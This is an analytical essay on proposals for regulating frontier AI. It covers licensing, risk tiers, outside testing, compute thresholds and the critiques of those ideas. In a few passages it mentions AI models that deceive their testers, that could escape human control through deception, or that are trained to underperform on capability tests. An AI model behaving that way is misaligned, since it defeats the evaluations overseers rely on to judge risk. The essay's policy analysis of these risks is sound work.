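"Frontier AI Regulation" lists registration requirements in its abstract, but its discussion of visibility doesn't explain what a developer would register, or when. A regulator would get months of warning if developers registered planned training runs, but very little if they registered finished models.

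### How would governments enforce the standards?

The mildest form of enforcement is certification. An industry body or another third party would check whether a company followed the standards, and the company could advertise the result. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that certification would be enough even for the best foundation models of 2023, let alone more dangerous ones. They still thought it was worth starting, because it would train auditors and get companies to set up internal controls that a stricter regime would also need.

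A supervisory authority would have the power to investigate and punish. "Frontier AI Regulation" took most of its examples from finance. American and European financial regulators publish the names of people they have sanctioned for insider trading, and an AI regulator could shame developers in the same way. It could also impose fines or, in very serious cases, shut a company out of the market. The paper mentioned criminal sentences for financial fraud as an example of more severe penalties. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar individuals from running listed companies, so the people who made a decision can be punished as well as their employer.

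To use these powers, the authority would have to find out about violations. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested that the authority might need to be able to demand information, inspect company premises and order audits. Companies might also have to report accidents above a certain level of severity. The paper left open which agency should do this.

Fines and bans follow a violation, whereas a licence lets a regulator intervene before one. Under the **deployment licence**, a developer would need permission before releasing a frontier model widely. It would get the licence by showing that it met the safety standards, and would keep it only as long as it went on meeting them. The authors compared this to medicines, which a company can sell only after proper testing. (Legal scholars have since disputed how well that comparison fits.)

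Under the **development licence**, a company would need permission to build the model at all. "Frontier AI Regulation" justified this mainly by the possibility of theft before release and the amount of use a model gets inside the company. It added that a deployment licence would miss a company that never offers its best model to the public and instead uses it in-house to create inventions or other intellectual property to sell. Such a company could still have a great effect on the world.

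To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. Because these duties would be hardest on small companies, the authors suggested that governments help them with the cost.

Few industries need permission merely to develop something, and the authors gave two American examples:

- **Experimental aircraft.** Builders need a special certificate before they can test an aircraft, and must fly it under special restrictions. This may look like mere research, but a test flight creates real risks.
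- **The Federal Select Agent Program.** Most people who possess, use or transfer certain highly dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government. They must also follow handling rules, go through security assessments and accept inspections.

The pathogen programme fits the fear of theft better, because it regulates possession rather than sale. But it depends on officials knowing which pathogens are dangerous, so that they can list them in a regulation. "Frontier AI Regulation" says that nobody can reliably tell beforehand which frontier models will be dangerous. A regulator would therefore have to license many harmless models to be sure of covering a harmful one. The aircraft rules handle this problem better, because they apply to any untested aircraft, even if nobody has found a fault in it.

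"Frontier AI Regulation" also noted that a government could license either the activity or the company, but did not choose between them. Regulators who license the activity have to judge every model, while those who license the company rely on its general competence and let it train one model after another without asking again.

#### When would licences be justified?

Anderljung and colleagues set two conditions. There should be evidence that an activity could cause large-scale harm, and other kinds of regulation should look inadequate. They thought the systems of 2023 did not meet this test.

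"Frontier AI Regulation" also listed what governments should have in place before they enforce any rules strictly. They need standards and tests, so that officials have a basis for licensing decisions, and someone to keep the rules up to date. The regulator also needs staff who understand the technology, because ignorance makes regulatory capture more likely. To prevent capture, the paper suggested rotating staff between posts and making former officials wait before working for companies they had regulated. It also recommended that regulators use independent experts and involve many interest groups in writing the rules.

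The demand for evidence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, the first good evidence may be a finished model that has them. A requirement to license development would then come too late for that model, and possibly for copies of it. The authors could reply that they wanted work on standards and visibility to begin at once so that a government could bring in licences quickly. But they did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, so a legislature that took their conditions literally could wait a long time.

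### What would a developer have to do?

The authors proposed four main duties for developers: assess a model's risks, let outsiders test it, base the decision to release it on the results, and repeat the assessment as new information comes in. They thought versions of these duties would also suit less capable models.

#### Testing the model

The risk assessment starts with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to run them both during training and immediately after it. Training can take months, and developers commonly save copies of the partly trained model along the way, which they can test to find problems early.

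In 2023 most of these tests were improvised. A tester would decide what the model should not do, then try different ways of getting it to do that. A negative result might mean that the model lacked the ability or that the tester had not found the right approach. "Frontier AI Regulation" called for tests that give consistent results across models, depend less on the tester's judgement and are safe to run. Its authors also hoped researchers would learn to predict dangerous capabilities from a model's data, algorithm and training computation. Later work on forecasting has shown that this is difficult even for harmless skills.

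A capability would count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk of harm compared with having no access. This increase is now usually called marginal risk. If instructions for making a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices used the same test, comparing people who had models with people who had only the internet. The same model may also be less dangerous in a society with better defences. The authors gave the example of companies that make DNA to order, which can screen their orders for worrying sequences.

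The other half of the assessment covers controllability, or how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Some of this is fairly easy to test, such as whether the model makes things up, or whether it refuses harmful requests even when someone is trying hard to get round its restrictions. It is much harder to tell whether a model can deceive the people testing it, so "Frontier AI Regulation" also proposed that developers study what happens inside a model. If researchers found that a model keeps an internal representation of what its user believes, and that this affects what it tells the user is true, they would have reason to think it could manipulate people, even if no conversation had yet shown it doing so.

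#### Letting outsiders test it

A company that examines its own product may miss things or prefer not to find them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted outside auditors, and outside experts who try to make the model misbehave, to examine it before release. They were quite specific about what these people would need:

- enough experience with advanced models to draw out abilities that are not obvious
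- access to the model in the form that customers would use, including any tools attached to it
- enough money, information and time for the level of risk
- a way to report their findings, either publicly or to a regulator
- arrangements for checking later changes quickly, because developers keep updating models after release.

"Frontier AI Regulation" warned that without these, an outside test could do harm by giving false assurance. A tester who has a week with a bare model may find no problems, and the company can then announce that independent experts found none.

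#### Deciding on release

The results would place the model in one of four tiers. The authors illustrated each with an example from biology.

| Assessed risk | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | No extra restrictions under frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person can, but has no new insights | Release with careful monitoring and limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties |
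| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict pathogens that escape vaccine immunity | Release only with safeguards such as checks on customers' identity, limits on fine-tuning and bans on certain uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture by itself | No release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

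A model belongs in the lowest tier only if it is extremely unlikely to pose a severe risk, even after users substantially improve it. The best models of 2023 could already do far more than answer school questions, so most of them would probably have gone into the second tier. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested that a model could leave the second tier after a monitoring period of perhaps 12 months if no clear evidence of severe risk emerged.

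The most difficult boundary is between the two highest tiers, because where a model with a dangerous ability goes depends on how much the assessor trusts its safeguards. A developer that trusts them would release the model with restrictions, while a more sceptical assessor would keep the same model off the market. Anderljung and colleagues asked for rigorous and fair procedures for sorting models, and for tests of the safeguards themselves. They did not settle who would make the final decision when the developer and the outside testers disagreed, and a regulator should expect such disagreements because a lot of money is at stake.

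#### Watching it after release

Since users keep finding ways to get more capability from a finished model, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. It would follow what customers were building, read research on new techniques and give people a way to report incidents. If the model moved to a higher tier, the developer would have to tighten the safeguards promptly. It would also need the legal and technical means to withdraw the model at short notice.

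Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are on other people's computers. "Frontier AI Regulation" therefore suggested that a developer could keep the ability to withdraw a model by not publishing its weights until doing so seemed safe enough. A duty that sounds like routine maintenance would thus rule out the open release of many models.

#### Further duties for frontier models

Anderljung and colleagues expected some rules to apply to frontier models alone. Developers would use the best available methods for making models behave as intended, protect them with state-of-the-art security and set up internal audit teams. Before training a large model, they would experiment with small versions to predict what it could do, and they would avoid training any model likely to have dangerous capabilities.

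They would also avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next. The authors suggested measuring a jump by training computation, with an adjustment for better algorithms. Their idea can be written as

C ≤ m × C₀ / e

where C is the computation a developer may use for its new model, C₀ is the computation used for the largest model known to be safe, m is the permitted multiple and e is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since that model. If new methods get twice as much out of each operation, e is 2 and the limit falls by half. The authors did not propose a value for m.

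Such a rule limits the size of each step but not how far developers can eventually go. With m at 4 and no change in efficiency, three steps would allow a model trained with 64 times as much computation. The rule slows developers down because somebody has to establish that each model is safe before it can serve as the base for the next, so it works only as well as the tests used to establish safety.

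### Whose opinions did the survey record?

"Frontier AI Regulation" supported several of these duties with figures from an expert survey. It first cited the finding that 98 percent of respondents agreed that labs should assess risks before deploying a model.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, had sent 92 people a list of 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. They defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. AGI labs meant companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though they also counted Microsoft and Meta. They received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023, so 98 percent means all but one person.

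Schuett and colleagues picked people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance and their willingness to take part, so they were not a random sample of AI researchers. Of those who replied, 25 worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or non-profits. The team, all from GovAI, acknowledged that it had probably favoured experts it already knew.

Schuett and Anderljung worked on both the survey and "Frontier AI Regulation". Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, seven also co-wrote the later paper (Avin, Barnhart, Collins, Hadfield, Ho, Trager and Whittlestone), and another seven are thanked in it for feedback. At least 14 of the 51 respondents therefore contributed to the paper that cited their answers as evidence. This means the survey and the paper are not independent of each other, though it does not make the answers insincere.

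The lab employees' answers are more informative. On a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, they averaged 1.54 across all the statements, compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics, even though their own employers would have to do these things. This may be because they had seen the risks up close, or because the statements were vague and labs already did several of the things on the list. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement.

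For an argument about regulation, the bigger limitation is that every statement was about what labs should do. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether governments should force them to do it. Respondents strongly supported reporting accidents and near misses to the authorities and other labs, which scored 1.7, but they were less keen on giving the state advance notice. Registering large training runs with a government body beforehand scored 1.1, the lowest of all the statements about development. Telling the authorities before deploying a powerful model scored 0.9, and on that question the lab employees averaged only 0.5, against 1.5 for academics. (With so few people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant.)

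Anderljung and colleagues quoted none of these results. The lowest figure they cited was the 84 percent who wanted independent researchers to have access to deployed models. They also recommended avoiding large jumps in capability without mentioning that 16.2 percent of respondents had disagreed with a similar statement, more than with any other in the survey. That statement was about deploying models much more capable than any existing ones, though, while their rule would measure jumps in computation. A statement that labs should increase computation only gradually scored higher, at 1.2 against 0.6.

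The survey is good evidence that people close to the leading labs thought risk assessments and outside testing were reasonable in the spring of 2023. It gives little support for making them mandatory, and that requirement distinguishes the paper from a list of good practices.

### How would the regime work for one developer?

Suppose an invented company, Oakmere, wants to build an assistant for scientists in a country that has adopted everything "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested, including both licences.

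Oakmere first works out how large a model it may train. The largest model known to be safe used 5 × 10^25 operations. The standard allows a fourfold increase, but algorithms have become twice as efficient since then, so the limit is 10^26 operations. Oakmere trains several small versions and predicts that the full model will summarise research papers very well but won't produce original ideas. It writes a risk assessment, shows the regulator how it will protect the weights and receives a development licence.

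Training takes four months. Oakmere tests saved copies of the model along the way and finds nothing alarming. When training ends, it runs the full set of evaluations and brings in outside biologists, who use the model with the same search and programming tools that customers will have. They conclude that it can read and combine large numbers of papers as well as a human expert, but has no new insights. This matches the paper's example for the second tier, where evaluations find no severe risk but considerable uncertainty remains. Oakmere gets its deployment licence and offers the model as an online service. It keeps the weights on its own servers and monitors how customers use the model.

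The first quarterly review finds nothing new. In the fifth month, a university group connects the assistant to specialised biology software and finds that together they can predict how a virus might escape vaccine immunity. The group wants to design better vaccines, but someone else could use the same ability to make a disease worse. The group reports the discovery to Oakmere, which repeats its risk assessment and moves the model to the third tier.

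Oakmere withdraws the service while it works on the problem. It starts checking who its customers are, restricts fine-tuning and limits the biological functions to approved laboratories. It must then have outside testers try to bypass these measures. If the testers fail, the assistant can return. If they succeed, the model belongs in the highest tier, and Oakmere must keep it offline, guard the weights and consider deleting it.

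This outcome depended on the university group reporting what it had found and on Oakmere keeping the weights to itself. If the group had kept quiet, Oakmere might not have noticed until the next review in the sixth month, and a less well-meaning user would have had the ability in the meantime. Meta's LLaMA leaked about a week after its release, so a month is a long time. If Oakmere had published the weights in the first month, despite the limits on second-tier models, it could have changed its own service but not the copies other people held.

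Without licences, which "Frontier AI Regulation" recommended only under certain conditions, Oakmere would still have the same duties. But if it skipped the outside tests to save time, it could still release the model. The supervisory authority could investigate afterwards and impose a fine, but by then the assistant might have been in use for months.

### Did the authors ask for too little?

Zach Stein-Perlman, whose online critique Bullock and Anderljung answered, thought the proposals far too weak for the danger. He complained that the authors backed licences only halfheartedly, did not call for government oversight of training runs or computing power, and did not say when a developer should stop a run.

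His complaint about stopping is largely correct. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that 93 percent of the survey's respondents wanted labs to pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but they did not make pausing one of their own standards. They came closest in suggesting that a developer might have to reach certain safety milestones before training. In the example above, they would have had Oakmere test its half-trained model, but they gave no rule for what it should do if the tests went badly.

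Bullock disagreed about oversight, pointing out that licensing development might well involve an agency watching over it, though he admitted that the paper had not stressed this. Stein-Perlman replied that the paper valued oversight as a way to keep regulators informed and passed over its more obvious use, which is to catch violations. He wanted a regime in which a developer that broke the rules during a training run could lose its licence before the run was over. "Frontier AI Regulation" discusses the tools this would require, including inspections, audits and the withdrawal of licences, but does not combine them in this way.

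Stein-Perlman objected most strongly to the passage on penalties. "Frontier AI Regulation" reserved market bans and harsher penalties for "particularly egregious instances" of non-compliance and harm. Its example was a company that repeatedly releases models which significantly help cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars in damage and ignores repeated instructions from its regulator. Stein-Perlman believed that a single violation involving a sufficiently advanced model might kill everyone, so he considered shaming and fining companies inadequate.

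Bullock thought this was a little unfair. He replied that no regulator achieves perfect compliance, and that neither the models of 2023 nor those expected very soon required it. The aim was to set up an ordinary regulatory process before far more dangerous models arrived, and to influence how companies developed the next few generations. He also suspected that bad publicity would affect the leading labs more than people might assume.

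The two men disagreed mainly about how much time regulators would have to learn. Regulators can sensibly start with mild penalties and strengthen them as they learn if they have several generations of fairly safe models to practise on, but such practice is worthless if the first serious violation could be catastrophic. The evidence on severe harm does not settle which of them was right.

The passage has a problem even for readers who don't share Stein-Perlman's fear of extinction. Anderljung and colleagues had argued that within days or weeks a dangerous model can spread so widely that it can't be recalled. Once a company has released several such models, the damage is done, and banning the company from the market won't bring the copies back. By their own reasoning, the regulator in their example should have acted after the first release at the latest, and preferably before it. They described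 a tool for this, the licence, but made it conditional on evidence and on the failure of other approaches.

Anderljung did not defend the passage. He thought the world would need "the more intense versions" of what the paper proposed, but that weaker recommendations were worth accepting to get a broad coalition behind the paper.

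## How could a rule tell which models it covers?

A duty to assess risks before training has to apply before the model exists, when nobody can test it. Research on forecasting gives little reason to trust predictions of a model's particular skills. Legislators who want to regulate dangerous models therefore have to identify them by something observable in advance. Anderljung and colleagues discussed several ways to do this in an appendix and found none fully satisfying.

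### What makes a model "frontier"?

The definition in "Frontier AI Regulation" covers foundation models that *could* have severely dangerous capabilities, even if nobody has yet found any. A definition limited to proven danger would apply too late for duties that begin before training. The paper's examples of such capabilities are help with weapons, personalised disinformation that needs little human instruction, cyber attacks of unprecedented power, and escaping human control through deception.

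"Frontier AI Regulation" left out narrow models, even very dangerous ones. Researchers once set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should deal with such tools, because anyone who builds one for that purpose intends the harm or can foresee it.

Defining frontier models by danger ties the rules to their purpose, but it is close to circular. Someone must judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply, and that is what the risk assessment is meant to establish. The authors who preferred a definition by novelty would have covered work that aims at new and broad capabilities, for instance training with more computation than any deployed system has used. A regulator could apply that test without judging danger,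 but a company that matched the most powerful model on the market would not be covered, even though its model would be just as dangerous.

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for law. "Foundation model" depends on broad training data, and they could not say exactly how broad. An expert regulator could keep a list of "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but the list might grow until it burdened ordinary development. A legislature could restrain the regulator by requiring it to weigh the scale and probability of harm, though the authors expected such estimates to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious".

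The word "frontier" adds to the confusion because it ordinarily means the leading edge, which fits the minority's definition better than the one the paper adopted. A model with dangerous capabilities stays dangerous after newer models overtake it, but few people would still call it a frontier model. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the term for the most advanced models at a given moment and warns against governing only those. Terms and definitions can affect policy agendas and how well laws can be enforced, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. "Frontier" is also flattering to the companies, since it makes whatever they build next sound like an advance, and it recalls American settlers taking land where other people already lived.

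### How would a compute threshold work?

The simplest option in the appendix is to cover any foundation model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, for example 10^26 FLOP. Developers carefully plan how much computation to use because it determines the cost, so they and the regulator can know before training starts whether the rule will apply.

A common estimate of training compute is

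C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training program performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25. The model would fall below the appendix's line but well above the 10^25 that the European Union later chose.

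Outsiders can check such figures against the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip at its full rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company that rents out the chips could notice a job of that size without seeing the developer's code or data.

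Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, assuming a low rental price for chips. "Frontier AI Regulation" had estimated $100 million or more. Both figures cover only computation, not staff.

The appendix also uses 10^26 as the limit of a blanket exemption. Models below the limit would be exempt, and the regulator would decide which of the rest to cover, whereas a threshold would automatically cover every model above it. The exemption was meant to assure small companies and academics that the rules would not apply to them. At first it would have exempted practically everybody, since by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model at 10^26.

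### Should the line move?

A fixed compute threshold becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match the result of a 10^26-operation training run three years later with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. That rate is very uncertain. If efficiency only doubles each year, the developer needs 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and if it grows fivefold each year, 8 × 10^23 is enough. Heim and Koessler found only a few studies of the question and no agreement on which measure of performance to use. The rate probably also differs between skills, since Zhang and colleagues found a contrast between mathematics and other benchmarks.

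Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula based on new models' benchmark scores, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. This would keep the threshold at roughly the same level of capability, but the rule would also cover much smaller developers. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At their prices, a 10^26 run that costs $70 million today would cost about $26 million in three years. A run at the lowered threshold of 3.7 × 10^24 would then cost just under $1 million, which many start-ups could afford.

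A fixed compute threshold would not keep the number of regulated models small. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 with more than 10^25. Heim and Koessler think a regulator might have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, or raise it if there is evidence that large models are harmless or that society has become better at defending itself.

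Another option in the appendix is to compare new models with ones already shown to be safe. If tests establish that a model has no dangerous capabilities, any planned model expected to perform worse can be exempt. The rules would then cover fewer models as regulators learned more. But it is hard to predict which models will perform worse. A new model may use less computation and less data than the safe one and still outperform it, because its developer has found a better algorithm. To spot this, the regulator would need details of the methods that companies guard most closely.

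Open-weight models cause a further problem for any compute-based threshold. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The model has then been trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but neither developer alone has used enough to cross the 10^26 threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested some minimal requirements for publishing models that are one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, training a model with 10^24 FLOP, two orders below, costs about $700,000, so the requirements would apply to some of the small developers whom the exemption was supposed to protect.

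### What did Sara Hooker object to?

Hooker, a co-author of the 2023 paper, concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^26 or 10^25 rather than another number. The 2023 paper had not justified 10^26 either, since it offered the figure only as an example.

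Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between computation and performance keeps changing. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters, the best scores on a public leaderboard rose from an average of 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent in about two years. Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model from her own lab, Cohere For AI, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She attributes such gains to better data and to techniques that add little or no training compute, such as giving a model tools or longer documents to read.

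These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. The comparisons are also better evidence about ordinary models than about the best ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

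Hooker is more convincing on measurement. Some models use only a few of their specialised parts for each input, and the rules did not specify whether the training of every part counted towards the threshold. A product may also combine several models that are each below the threshold. The 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a developer could avoid it by keeping such data under half of the total. Regulators can close these gaps with more detailed definitions, but then the threshold loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

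Hooker would replace the fixed number with a relative one. Regulators would rank models on an index that combined computation with other measures, such as tests for specific risks, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. The European Union similarly defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60 percent of the median. Ranking models would give regulators a predictable workload and direct some attention to models already in use. It would not work well for rules on development, because a model can't be tested before it is built, and its developer could not know beforehand where it would rank. A fixed percentage would also select models even if all of them were harmless, and miss some dangerous ones if a fifth of all models were dangerous.

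### Is a crude filter good enough?

Heim and Koessler answered Hooker directly. They were not neutral, since both worked at GovAI, which four of the 2023 paper's authors gave as an affiliation. They still conceded that training compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute is correlated with a model's loss, loss with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect.

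They thought a compute threshold was still the best initial filter. Developers of models above it would have to notify the government and test the models, and the results would determine which safeguards were necessary. EU law similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, although a large audience does not prove that a platform is harmful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute thresholds should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A licensing system could use compute to decide which developers have to apply, then grant licences on other grounds.

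Capability tests track risk more closely, but they make a poor first filter. Nobody can run them before training, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A company could also choose easy tests, or train its model to do badly on them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects evaluations as the primary threshold because they cannot account for every potential risk.

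Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as the 2023 paper's limit on jumps in capability would. They advised regulators not to use it yet, because researchers had not agreed on how to measure it and outsiders might need confidential information to check it.

The filter argument answers much of Hooker's case about large models that turn out to be weak, since further tests can clear them. It is less effective for small models that turn out to be dangerous, because they are not selected for testing. Heim and Koessler responded partly with a forecast that techniques applied after pre-training would keep improving models, but would not let a small model "leapfrog" several generations and match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

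### What did reasoning models change?

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, cast doubt on that forecast. It is a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, treat o1 as the clearest case against compute thresholds. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both fields.

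These models also do better on many tasks when they generate more reasoning before answering. Generating 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 takes roughly a hundred times as much computation, but the model's training compute stays the same. A threshold based on training compute therefore treats the two uses as equally risky.

Counting the training itself became harder too. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computation. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers thought post-training took 10 to 20 percent of the total and expected the share to rise. Leaving it out had become harder to justify, but including it raises awkward questions:

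- If one model writes training data for another, does the computation spent on writing it count?
- Does a failed run count if the developer restarts it from a saved copy?
- If a model keeps learning while people use it, when does its training end?

Lawmakers could answer all of these questions, but American states might answer them differently, so the same model could be regulated in one state and not in another.

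*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation to the list of problems. A developer that trains a small model on a large model's outputs can get comparable capabilities with much less computation, and may stay below the threshold.

Training compute remains a fair guide to which companies to watch, but it has become a worse guide to which of their models are dangerous. Distillation, like Alpaca's low-cost imitation of ChatGPT, still depends on somebody training a large model. OpenAI made o1-mini alongside a larger model, so a regulator looking for the companies at the frontier would easily have found OpenAI. Large training runs also still seemed worthwhile in 2026, as with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers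 to provide for replacing the metric as well as changing the number.

### Should the law cover developers instead?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers rather than to individual models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on a defined kind of AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A developer knows its budget before training begins, so the rule can apply by then without anyone having to predict what a model will do. It would cover everything the company built, including small models such as o1-mini.

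It would also cover dangers that don't come from a particular model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, hire someone who sabotages its security systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety body. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. They argue that medicines are different because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. This counts against the 2023 paper's comparison of a deployment licence to drug approval, since developers keep changing their models after release.

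They also object that any definition based on danger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because the rules would begin to apply once they found one. A spending threshold avoids that incentive.

It still relies on vague definitions. The spending covered by the sample text is spending on models trained on "extensive, diverse datasets" and intended for a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is about as hard to define as "foundation model". A company might also split its research among several subsidiaries to keep each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat connected companies as one, and that cheating would be obvious among the five to ten American firms they have in mind.

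The sample limit is high. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, a company could do 14 in a year for less than $1 billion in computation. It would have other expenses, but a developer could still train a model above the 2023 paper's suggested threshold without being covered. One remedy is a mixed rule, which would cover all the activities of any company that has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could be a sensible intermediate step, though it would bring back some of the difficulties of counting computation.

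Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about developers well behind the frontier. If many small groups could build models that help people make biological weapons, a law aimed at the biggest spenders would miss most of the danger. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer to how governments should regulate those models.

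## What did open-source advocates object to?

Open-source advocates have feared since the week the 2023 paper came out that limits on who may possess a model would threaten liberty. In "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment", Howard argued that rules on developing AI models could concentrate power so severely that they might destroy society. "Dislightenment" refers to a reversal of the Enlightenment, when, by his account, Western societies began to trust the public with education and the vote instead of reserving them for an elite.

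Howard knew the proposals well because the authors had arranged for him to review drafts. After the European Parliament added sweeping rules on foundation models to its version of the EU's AI Act, he broadened his review to cover any regulation of model development. He consulted more than 70 experts, and Anthropic's Jack Clark commented on both the essay and the paper it attacked. In Marginal Revolution's *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023), an economics blogger reprinted the essay's abstract and urged readers not to forget "these basic truths".

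### How did Howard's argument run?

Howard considered two futures. In one, AI levels off as an important but manageable technology, and the proposed rules turn out to be unnecessary. A few companies might capture a valuable market, which he thought a shame but bearable. In the other, AI becomes by far the most powerful technology in human history. He argued that the rules would do most damage in that case:

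1. A foundation model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can make one that is incapable of misuse.
2. A developer who has to guarantee safety must therefore keep the full model from the public and offer a narrow service instead, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.
3. People inside the company can do much more with the full model than customers can do through the service. They can also use it to build better models, so their advantage grows.
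4. Anyone who wants to compete now needs a full model. Rich organisations train their own, while others turn to theft, bribery or blackmail, or work their way into the companies and government departments that control access.
5. Power collects in the hands of these groups, and everybody else depends on services that they control.

He estimated that training a frontier model cost about $100 million, which any large company could afford. The start-up Inflection AI had just raised $1.3 billion, mostly to spend on chips, and he thought hundreds of companies could pay even that. If they couldn't, he added, theft would be the only way to compete.

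Howard's argument depends heavily on the word "guarantee". He gives the example of a computer that nobody could use to email a blackmail threat, which is indeed impossible to build. But Anderljung and colleagues proposed standards for severe risks to public safety, so a model that occasionally helps a blackmailer could pass. Howard's strict reading is partly understandable, because they wrote of ensuring that frontier models "are harnessed in the public interest", which no regulator can ensure.

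He may also have overestimated how much a narrow service protects a company's lead. Customers can't copy a model through its service, but they can narrow the gap by training their own model on its outputs, as Alpaca's developers found.

Howard's argument about theft is also in tension with his warning that control would create a lasting elite. He calls the attempt to control AI "pointless and ineffective" because anyone can copy a file of numbers, but if copying were that easy, the full model would soon reach everybody and the elite would lose its advantage. For both claims to hold, controls would have to keep out ordinary people but not criminals, governments or large companies. Many black markets work that way, but after the LLaMA leak anyone could download the model.

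### Would the rules have ended open release?

Howard concluded that the paper's safety proposals were incompatible with open-source frontier models. He quoted its advice to avoid open-sourcing potentially dangerous capabilities "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". He did not quote the passage just before it, in which Anderljung and colleagues wrote that open models lower the cost of advanced AI, let academics study larger models than they could otherwise afford, and help the public hold developers to account. They called open release potentially "an important public good" and wanted tighter handling only for frontier models.

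Such a rule would have affected few open projects in July 2023. By Howard's own account, the best open language models were then about as good as the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones and worse than GPT-4. Howard also overstates how far "Frontier AI Regulation" would have restricted publication. A developer could still have published a frontier model once assessors had allowed for substantial improvements by users and found no severe risk.

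He was right that an open project would be in trouble if it caught up with the leading models. Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous, so they would treat the project's model as potentially dangerous from the start. If tests were inconclusive, the model would go into a tier that limits the transfer of weights to high-risk parties for perhaps a year. Publishing the weights would give them to everyone, including those parties, so the limit would effectively ban an open project from publishing them.

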